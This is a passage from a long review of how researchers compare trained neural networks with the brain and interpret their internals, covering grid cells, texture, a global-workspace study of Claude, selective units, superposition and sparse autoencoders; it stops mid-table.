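These results made object recognition a plausible task for the inferotemporal cortex, but they didn't exclude other tasks. To exclude them, researchers need to compare networks trained on different tasks. In 2021 Kshitij Dwivedi and colleagues compared such networks with brain scans of people looking at pictures of scenes. Networks trained on simple visual tasks, such as finding edges, best matched the early visual areas. Networks trained to recover three-dimensional layout best matched areas along the upper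 visual pathway, which leads towards the parietal cortex. Networks trained on the meaning of a scene best matched the lower pathway, which leads to the inferotemporal cortex.

This broad division matches what neuroscientists had learned from brain damage, which makes it more credible. For a less familiar area, the method can only rank the tasks that researchers thought to include. The top-ranked task may be close to the area's real task, or it may only have more in common with it than the others do.

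### Different networks that match equally well

Rankings are also hard to interpret when very different networks score about the same. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study of the human inferotemporal cortex, compared nine network designs and found that all did equally well after being trained on images and fitted to the brain data. Their shared structure, a series of layers that apply nonlinear filters to small regions of the image, seemed more important than their differences.

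The task may also sometimes make little difference. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions of activity in networks with varied designs and training goals. Some dimensions recurred across the networks, including both simple image statistics and high-level properties related to meaning. A network could therefore match a brain area through features that most networks learn from natural images, whatever their task.

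Suppose an area's activity has ten equally important dimensions, and almost any network would learn nine of them. A network trained on the right task captures all ten and scores 100%, while one trained on a wrong task captures nine and scores 90%. Both look like good models of the area, and only the last 10% distinguishes the tasks. If noise limits all scores to about 60%, the gap shrinks to about 6 percentage points.

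The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the more general idea that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representations. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) treats convergence as the default and asks where representations diverge. The divergences are more useful than the convergence for inferring what a module does.

Researchers can look for the cause of a match between a network and the brain by changing one aspect of the network at a time. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) studied a family of image networks that learned without category labels. They systematically varied the model, its training and its data to separate the contribution of each. Comparing two ready-made networks that differ in all three cannot separate these contributions.

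### The dispute over grid cells

The sharpest dispute about task-trained networks concerns grid cells, which lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. As an animal walks across a floor, each grid cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern. Many neuroscientists think these cells help with *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. For example, an animal that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north ends up 5 metres from its starting point.

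Starting in 2018, several groups trained artificial networks on path integration and found units with grid-like firing. The result seemed similar to that of the parietal study, because training on a plausible task had produced an unusual kind of unit that nobody had designed into the network.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this interpretation in 2022. They trained thousands of networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to path-integrate, but only a small share developed grid-like units, and these depended on particular choices by the experimenters. One important choice was to have many of the networks reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which fires around a single location, instead of giving coordinates. The researchers argued that such choices, rather than path integration itself, could have produced the grids.

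Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published one of the original models, replied later that year. They said their theory had already specified when grid cells should appear. In the new simulations, the cells appeared under those conditions but not under others.

The theory gives a special role to the shape of the place cells. Suppose a place cell's activity is a smooth bump of width 1 minus a wider bump of width 2, so that nearby locations excite it and those a little further away inhibit it. If the two bumps have the same total size, the strength of each spatial frequency k in this pattern is

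S(k) = exp(−k²/2) − exp(−2k²).

| Frequency k | Narrow bump alone | Narrow bump minus wide bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The narrow bump alone is strongest at a frequency of 0, which doesn't favour any repeating pattern. After the wide bump is subtracted, the strongest frequency is close to 1, so hidden units can contribute to the output most efficiently with patterns that repeat at about that frequency. Waves of this frequency can run in any direction across the floor. If the units' activity cannot be negative, the theory favours a combination of three waves at 60° to one another, whose combined peaks form a triangular grid.

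Sorscher and colleagues seem to be right that the grids are not a fluke of the settings. But their reply also confirms that path integration produces grids only with an additional assumption about what the network has to output. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete doubted that real place cells have the form this assumption requires. The networks therefore support a more specific hypothesis than "grid cells are for path integration", and the additional assumption needs its own evidence from the brain. The planar gains in the parietal network depend less on the choice of output, because they appeared with both forms.

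### Matching the brain through texture

*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) questions whether object recognition explains the match between networks and the visual cortex at all. It argues that texture accounts for much of the networks' success at predicting human visual responses. It also points out that making networks better at recognising objects does not reliably make them better at predicting neural responses, which weakens the pattern Yamins and colleagues found.

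Texture here means which local features an image contains, regardless of their overall arrangement. Researchers can isolate it by making a new image that keeps certain statistics of the original. One widely used method, described in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, compares the feature maps inside a trained network. Suppose a curve detector responds at four positions with activities of (1, 1, 0, 0), and a straight-line detector responds with (0, 1, 1, 0). Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products gives 1. Doing the same for each list with itself gives 2. Shuffling the four positions doesn't change these totals, so an image can match all of them and still have its parts in the wrong places.

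Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with such images in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people viewing 200 pictures in three versions: the original, a texture version, and the object without its background. They then used five kinds of network to predict how much the activity patterns differed from picture to picture. The networks' responses to the texture versions predicted brain activity evoked by the originals almost as well as their responses to the originals did, even though the objects were unrecognisable in the texture versions.

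This result is striking, but scalp recordings blur together the activity of large areas. The texture images also came from an image network, so they preserved the kind of information such networks measure. This may have favoured the result.

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner used brain scans to study category-selective areas. Activity there distinguished between categories of object but not between natural images and scrambled ones with matching features, a difference people notice easily. Networks trained to classify photographs were similarly insensitive to how the features were arranged. So a network may match these areas because both encode local features, and perhaps neither explains how people perceive a whole object.

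Results from individual neurons are less uniform. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used the neuron-guided image generation described earlier with two kinds of generator, one suited to textures and the other to objects. Cells in the primary visual cortex and V4 aligned more with textures. Many cells in the posterior inferotemporal cortex responded equally well to both kinds of image and seemed to prefer small motifs shared by both, rather than whole objects.

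Brains and networks could both rely on texture yet represent it differently. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* reports a mismatch between the networks' textures and human perception. Texture may therefore explain more about why current networks predict brain activity than about what the visual cortex is for.

### Predicting in both directions

The usual test measures how well a network predicts the brain, and a network can pass it while doing a great deal that the brain does not. Suppose a brain area represents one variable, s, and a network represents both s and an unrelated variable, t. The network predicts the brain area perfectly, even though the area's activity can be used to predict only s in the network.

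Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar tested how well networks predict neural responses and how well neural responses predict the networks' features. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026), they recorded from 288 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques, using 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The networks predicted the neural responses fairly well, but the neural responses did not explain many of the networks' features. Each monkey's neurons could predict the other's, so this failure was probably not just a limitation of the method.

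Larger networks and networks optimised for a single task did better in the usual direction and worse in the reverse one. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* quotes Kar as saying that the parts of the networks that align with the brain also predict human behaviour better. This suggests that researchers should compare those parts with the brain instead of treating the whole network as a model of it.

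Experimenters can also test competing models by using them to design new images. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed to predict neural activity equally well. Researchers used each model to create images that should drive neurons to chosen levels of firing, then showed the images to monkeys. On these images, the models no longer performed equally. This is a harder test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, where shared features may be enough for a good score.

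Both tests help eliminate poor models, but a model that passes them may still have a different function from the brain area it predicts. Höfling et al. (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, accept the usual scores for finding models that predict neural activity well. They ask for stronger evidence to support claims that a model and a brain compute in the same way, such as evidence that the model reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions.

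### Describing voxels by changing pictures

Other methods use a network to generate hypotheses about what drives each part of the brain, without starting from a candidate task, and then test those hypotheses by changing images. *Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Encoding Reveals Fine-Grained Functional Selectivity in Human Visual Cortex* (Grosbard, Geva and Yovel, 2026) did this for 83,071 voxels from four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs in a scanner.

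The researchers first trained an *encoder*, a network that predicts each voxel's response to an image. It used the internal activity of LLaVA, a model that handles both pictures and language, and learned which parts of an image to weight most heavily for each voxel. It explained about 30% of the variance in the responses on average, and from roughly zero to 78% for individual voxels.

To find out what the encoder relied on for a particular voxel and image, Grosbard and colleagues took these steps:

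- They measured how much each part of the image's internal representation contributed to the prediction, and kept the top 50 parts.
- They used LLaVA's own vocabulary to turn each part into ten words, which gave 500 words in all.
- They had a language model summarise the words in a short description of what seemed to drive the voxel.
- They gave the description to an image generator and used the encoder to predict the voxel's response to the new picture.

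If the description captures what matters, the response to the new picture should be close to the recorded response to the original. The predictions were closer than those from descriptions based on 50 randomly chosen parts or the 50 parts that had contributed least. Grosbard and colleagues also applied the method to artificial units whose preferences they had chosen in advance, and it recovered those preferences.

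They then edited images to add or remove the supposed features. The predicted response changed in the expected direction, and changed more when they combined descriptions from many images into a profile of the voxel. In regions known to prefer certain categories, the profiles recovered those preferences and showed finer differences between voxels.

The edits are causal evidence about the encoder, but nobody in this experiment was scanned again while viewing the generated or edited pictures. If the encoder has learned a misleading shortcut, the method could describe that shortcut accurately, and tests on the encoder would confirm that description. For example, if boats nearly always appear with water in the photographs, the encoder might predict a response to water from a voxel that actually responds to boats. Removing the water would then lower the predicted response but not necessarily the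 real one.

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) took this additional step by showing people in a scanner images generated to activate chosen brain regions. The images reliably activated those regions. Combining this kind of test with the more detailed descriptions would provide stronger evidence.

Even a confirmed description of what drives a voxel would not show what the brain uses the voxel's activity for. A voxel that responds to kitchens might help someone recognise a room, plan a route through it, or remember where the cups are. The method also assumes that a voxel detects features that words can describe. This is a reasonable starting point for areas that respond most to faces or places, but less so for an area that combines variables nobody has named.

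### Testing a language model for a global workspace

Researchers can also look in an artificial network for a function proposed for the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, most processing in the brain happens outside awareness, in specialised systems that work in parallel. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many of those systems can use it. A person can report this information, keep it in mind and reason with it.

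Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They used a technique called the Jacobian lens to find activity that the model is poised to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. If increasing the activity in some direction by 0.1 raised the score for the word "France" by 0.5, the entry would be 5. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of representations they found the *J-space*. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the J-space as lying in a band of the model's middle layers.

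This approach avoids the circle described at the start because it identifies parts of the code by their relation to the output, without assuming what any single unit means. It can also find signals that other methods easily miss. According to Anthropic, J-space patterns are smaller than other representations but still causally affect tasks that depend on them. An analysis that keeps only the largest sources of variation could leave them out, as happened with the hard feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

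Gurnee and colleagues then tested the J-space for five properties of a global workspace. They report that the model can state the J-space's contents, deliberately bring them to mind and hold them there, and use them for intermediate steps in silent reasoning. Later computations can also use the same content in different ways. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Finally, much of the model's routine processing does not depend on the J-space. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

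Some of the five properties are stronger evidence than others. A method that looks for activity the model is ready to verbalise is partly guaranteed to find contents the model can report. Flexible use is better evidence, because a representation could affect whether the model says "France" without helping it name the French currency. The selective effect of blocking the J-space is also informative, since general damage to the network should affect fluency and grammar as well.

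The results therefore support the claim that part of the model does a job like the one proposed for the brain's workspace, but they don't establish that it does the job in the same way. In the brain theory, connections running in both directions between distant areas keep the information active, whereas a language model's activity passes through its layers in one direction for each new piece of text. The five tests also look for a function that researchers had already described, so a module with an unfamiliar job could fail all of them and we still wouldn't know what it does.

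Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache were well placed to judge the comparison because they had helped develop the theory of the global neuronal workspace. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is informed criticism, not a separate replication. Its title also raises the question of whether such a workspace would be conscious. Evidence about what the J-space does for the model cannot answer that without a theory connecting this function to consciousness.

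## Can a trained network's activity be separated into readable units?

A network would be much easier to interpret if investigators could split its activity into parts that each stand for one thing. The first candidates were the network's own units. In 2017, researchers found a unit in a text-predicting network that tracked the sentiment of the text. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes how this unit, like the concept cells in the human brain, influenced many later studies. But the paper also cites a test in which removing the unit had mixed effects on the network's performance, so a unit that is easy to describe may not be one the network needs.

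### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the two go together in networks that classify images. They scored each unit with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activity for the class that excites it most and r is its average activity for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. In the earlier example with eight objects, each unit of the local code scores 1. The first unit of the dense code scores only 0.4, because m is 1 and r is 3/7, even though it carries more information. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that the index misses information of this kind, but they got similar results with a measure that includes it.

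They then silenced units one at a time by holding their activity at zero, and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less.

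Networks that did better on new images also relied less on individual units. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising each image. These networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels as more units were silenced. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

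These results seemed to undermine the study of selective units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Such losses barely affect overall accuracy because a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points.

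The bed unit was not unusual. In the last convolutional layer, which applies the same filters across the whole image, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these results, although the largest drop across 365 classes will usually be above zero by chance alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28 points on average, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

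In this network too, selectivity predicted the overall loss poorly, but it predicted the largest loss in any one class well, so the two studies are compatible. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture: some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

Bau et al. (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, compared the activity of each unit in a scene classifier with the positions of labelled objects, and found units that matched a wide variety of objects. They then switched small sets of units on or off in a network that generates scenes, which added or removed objects. The added objects adapted to their surroundings. These changes are stronger evidence about what units do than a fall in accuracy, because they are the changes that the units' tuning would predict. Because the experiment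 switched sets of units, it does not show that any single unit is sufficient.

### Do networks need selective units?

Removing a unit from a finished network shows whether that network relies on it, but another network might do the same job without any such unit. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos changed what the training rewarded:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity.

Training makes the loss as small as possible, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up.

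In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the average selectivity was 0.22 without the extra term. Leavitt and Morcos could reduce it by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change in accuracy of about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy to about 60% when α was 2 and to about 30% when α was 5. Many units in these networks had stopped responding to any input, but accuracy still fell when the networks used a kind of unit that cannot fail in this way.

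A network could have satisfied the new rule by rotating its code, which would leave the selectivity intact in combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with a similarity measure that ignores rotations. The low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so training had done more than rotate the code. Combinations of units must still carry information about the class, because the output layer computes its result from a weighted sum of their activity. A unit whose average activity is 2% higher for one class than for the others has a selectivity of only about 0.01, but later weights can amplify many such small differences.

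The experiment is good evidence that networks can classify well without selective units. It used only one image set, with ten classes, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that the result might not hold for larger, more natural image sets. They also leave open why selectivity appears if networks don't need it. One possible reason is that nonlinear units make some axes more useful than others, as the matching experiments described earlier suggest.

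### Selective units in recent networks

Selective units are still easy to find in image networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, examined 35 networks with the test used to locate human brain regions selective for faces, scenes, bodies or words. Every trained network, but none of the untrained ones, had robustly selective units.

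But the units did not respond quite like the brain regions they resembled. Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses to 515 photographs in nine brain regions of eight people. The typical correlation between two people was 0.71 for a region's overall response and 0.47 for the pattern of activity within it. Between networks and people, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.21. Some differences were systematic. For example, the human face area responds about as strongly to animal faces as to human ones, and a scene area responds less when the scene contains people. The units reproduced neither effect.

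They also removed the selective units from the networks and tried to predict the brain responses from the remaining units. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. These results come from a conference poster abstract, which gives few details of the method. Prince and colleagues tested recognition instead, and found that it suffered when they silenced selective units. A network may need its face units to recognise faces even if its other units predict the brain's face area just as well.

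*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looked for selective units in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave the network records of patients arriving at an emergency department and four outcomes to predict, such as transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. They then compared the activity of each of its 2,304 units with the patients' diagnoses.

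They first ranked the units by how much information each one carried about a diagnosis. A unit's score for that diagnosis is the negative logarithm of the fraction of units that rank at least as high. Its selectivity is that score divided by the sum of its scores for all the diagnoses. The best example, in the intensive care task, was a unit for congenital abnormalities. It ranked fifth of the 2,304 units, so its score was −log(5/2304) = 6.13. Its selectivity was 0.73, so its scores for all the other diagnoses added up to only about 2.3.

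No unit had a selectivity above 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner do not claim to have found a grandmother cell. The best unit was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. Their test assumes that units and diagnoses are independent of one another, but related diagnoses are not. Most units were not selective for any diagnosis. A simple search can therefore find a few readable units, but keeping only those would leave out most of the network.

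### More features than units

If units respond to several unrelated things only because the network's code is rotated, as described earlier, rotating it back would make them readable. Separation is harder if the network uses *superposition*, which means it represents more features than it has units. It then cannot give each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so no rotation can separate them completely.

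Suppose a network has two units and three features. It can place the features at 120° to one another, along the directions

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

We read a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two units' activities, using the feature's direction as the weights. When only the first feature is active, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first is correct, but the other two should be 0. A threshold that sets negative readouts to 0 corrects them.

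| Active features | Activity of the two units | Readouts | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active together, each appears at half its actual strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the network's activity is the same as when none are. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 5% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. That share rises to 57% if each is active half the time.

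Larger networks can represent many more features with little interference. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular, so the weighted sum for one picks up only about 3% of the other. With ten other features active, the errors partly cancel and typically add up to about 10% of the signal, which a threshold can remove, but with 1,000 active, the typical error is as large as the signal.

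The single units are hard to read in this arrangement. In the table, the first unit's activity rises for feature 1 and falls for features 2 and 3, while the second unit's activity rises for one of these two and falls for the other. Separating the activity into one readable part per feature requires finding three directions in a two-dimensional space. Principal component analysis can't do this, because it returns at most two directions here and makes them perpendicular.

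### Sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists had already worked on a similar problem. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns that could be added together to rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. They called this approach *sparse coding*. Although they had not built edges into the method, it learned short edges and stripes at particular angles, much like the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex.

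A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, applies the same idea to the activity of a network. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which receives an activity pattern from the network under study and tries to reproduce it. The hidden layer usually has many more units than the pattern has numbers. Researchers call these hidden units *latents*. Each latent has a direction in the space of activity patterns, and the SAE adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the original pattern:

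rebuilt pattern = constant + Σ aᵢdᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activity of latent i, which is never negative, and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

|pattern − rebuilt pattern|² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active latents for each pattern.

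Because of the penalty, training favours some sets of directions over others. In the earlier example with two units and three features, if exactly one feature is active at a time, an SAE with one latent for each feature can rebuild every pattern perfectly with a total activity of 1. An SAE with one latent for each positive or negative direction along the units' axes could also rebuild every pattern perfectly, but it would need two latents for feature 2, with activities of 0.5 and 0.87, for a total of 1.37. Its average total activity over the three features would be 1.24, so training would favour the first SAE.

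An SAE computes its latents in one step, whereas the original form of sparse coding searches for the best combination of patterns for every new image. The single step makes an SAE fast enough for the enormous number of activity patterns that a language model produces, but it may miss the sparsest combination. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trace the method from Olshausen and Field through work on deep networks in 2007 to its use on language models from 2023. To learn what a latent represents, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it, or ask a language model to describe those texts.

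### Can people read these features more easily?

Most of the early evidence that such features are readable came from the researchers' own judgement. In one comparison from 2023, a single author scored 162 features. Colin and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Local vs distributed representations*, with 560 participants from outside the research team.

They started with 80 units from an image network and collected the 300 photographs that activated each one most strongly. For each unit, they split the network's activity for those photographs into a small number of directions and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. They used non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE. It also rebuilds activity by adding up parts, but without an SAE's explicit penalty.

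Each participant saw photographs for either single units or these directions. Nine photographs on the right of the screen strongly activated the unit or direction, and nine on the left did not. The participant had to choose which of two new photographs, shown in between, belonged with those on the right. This is easy if the nine photographs on the right share one obvious visual pattern.

Colin and colleagues excluded participants who failed practice trials or attention checks, which left 393 people and 15,720 answers. People who saw directions did better than people who saw single units, and the advantage grew in the deeper layers. The first experiment had a weakness: someone could succeed by noticing that all the photographs on the left showed monkeys and none on the right did. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues tried to match the kinds of object on the two sides. A third added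 synthetic images to the photographs. The directions were easier in all three experiments.

Setting a direction's activity to zero usually reduced the network's score for its chosen answer more than doing the same to a single unit. The directions were therefore generally more important to the network's answer, as well as easier to interpret.

This is good evidence that combinations of units can look more coherent than single units, but Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for understanding and point out that people can group pictures correctly without knowing what unites them. The method also chose the strongest direction within the photographs that most activated each unit. A few coherent directions chosen this way might still leave much of a layer's activity unexplained.

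*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses two more demanding tasks. Participants see photographs that strongly activate a feature, with the relevant areas highlighted, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task they click where they expect the feature to be in a new image, and in the other they describe the feature. Someone who has only noticed that the photographs look alike would find both tasks harder than choosing between two pictures.

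### Larger dictionaries and smaller parts

Readable parts would be most useful if they were the network's real building blocks. By Leask and colleagues' definition, the list of parts would then have to be unique, complete and atomic (no part could be divided further). They found that SAEs produce lists that are neither complete nor atomic.

Researchers compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changed. Suppose the true pattern is (3, 4) and the small SAE rebuilds it as (3, 0), for a squared error of 16. If we add a latent that contributes (0, 4), the error falls to 0, so the latent carries information that the small SAE had missed. If we instead add one that contributes (3, 0), the result is (6, 0) and the error rises to 25, because the SAE now represents the same thing twice.

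Leask and colleagues did this with eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, and two SAEs for a newer model. The GPT-2 SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents. Each larger SAE contained latents of both types. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete, and making them larger kept adding information.

Larger SAEs also combined features that smaller ones kept apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If colour and shape have perpendicular directions of length 1, the total activity for a blue square falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on total activity therefore favours a "blue square" latent, even if the network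 represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents to look for such combinations. It split many latents into recognisable parts. For example, it split a latent for Einstein into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

The Einstein latent is still a useful part to study if later layers use the whole combination to retrieve facts about Einstein. Studying only a smaller part, such as "Germany", would then miss how the network uses the combination. The same difficulty came up earlier with units for different pieces of toast. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique list of basic parts exists, and they recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

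### Features that change from run to run

SAEs also fail the test of uniqueness, because two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activity, can learn substantially different latents if their weights start from different random values. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order each time. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time.

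Two latents counted as a match if the angle between their directions was at most about 45° (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5%.

The unstable latents mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents and measured how well the SAE still rebuilt the activity, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next word from the rebuilt version. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage.

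Stable and unstable latents also differed in content. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, a language model correctly classified latents as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

A latent might fail to reappear because it was noise, or because another run divided the same region of the space differently. The second explanation is easiest to see with features that lie around a circle. Leask and colleagues mention that GPT-2's activity for the days of the week forms a cycle. One SAE could cover the plane of such a circle with three latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another could use 60°, 180° and 300°. Both SAEs would have found the same plane, but none of their latents would match, because the closest pairs are 60° apart, with a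 cosine of 0.5.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they occupied in one run closely matched those in other runs. But this subspace had an effective size of around 60% of the layer's dimensions, so two such subspaces would overlap a good deal by chance. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions gave more specific evidence. It worked nearly as well on a new run as on the run used to train it, so the unstable latents must tend to lie in the same region each time.

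Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial data set with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Of these, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an SAE latent from the crowded plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, though they do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

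Longer training did not eliminate the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion words and word fragments. The SAE's design mattered more than the length of training.

| How the SAE limits activity | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 64 most active | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
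| Keeps the 80 most active | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The simple penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. The SAEs in the last two rows explain the same amount of variance but have very different shares of unstable latents, so better reconstruction doesn't always mean less stability. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly trained an SAE starting from those. This SAE was more stable than a standard one and reconstructed the activity almost as well, but the method required training several SAEs first.

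As a control, they trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few latents were stable across runs, but automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the corresponding feature, and recurrence across runs is a better sign. But recurrence can't rule out every error, because a penalty that favors a "blue square" latent in one run will probably favor it in the others.

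### Are the features useful in practice?

Researchers have also tested SAEs on practical tasks, since a method can be useful even if it falls short of finding a network's basic parts. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Readouts fitted to SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear readouts fitted to the model's own activity, especially on kinds of request not used for fitting. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

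One likely reason is that an SAE discards part of the activity. Even the better SAEs in the table leave about 10% of the variance unexplained. An SAE could lose a small but important feature, like the hard one in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, and have a good reconstruction score. A readout fitted to the original activity could still use that feature.

The comparison is also a little unfair to SAEs, because a fitted readout needs labelled examples of something the investigator has already thought of, while SAEs are meant to find features that nobody knew to look for. An incomplete or unstable latent can still be a valuable lead if someone then tests it in another way. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports using SAEs like this, but counts against treating their latents as a full inventory of what a network represents. These weaknesses partly motivated the attempts, described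 earlier, to decompose weights instead of activity.

### Separating the signals in one neuron

Sparse decomposition has also returned to neuroscience. Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe Deconvolutional Unrolled Neural Learning (DUNL), a method that separates the signals a single neuron mixes together. They say it grew out of several years of work at Harvard that began before SAEs became popular for language models.

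An SAE for a language model splits the combined activity of many units at one moment. DUNL can work with a single neuron because it splits the neuron's activity over time. It assumes that each kind of event produces a response with a typical shape, called a *kernel*, and that the neuron's firing rate depends on the sum of these responses. Its sparsity assumption is that events are rare. For every trial, the method estimates when each kernel occurred and how strong it was, while also learning the kernels' shapes.

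For example, a dopamine neuron's response to an event reflects both the event's salience (how much it stands out) and its value to the animal. Suppose that, over three successive intervals, the kernel for salience is (4, 2, 0) and the kernel for value is (0, 2, 4).

| Salience | Value | Firing in the three intervals | Total |
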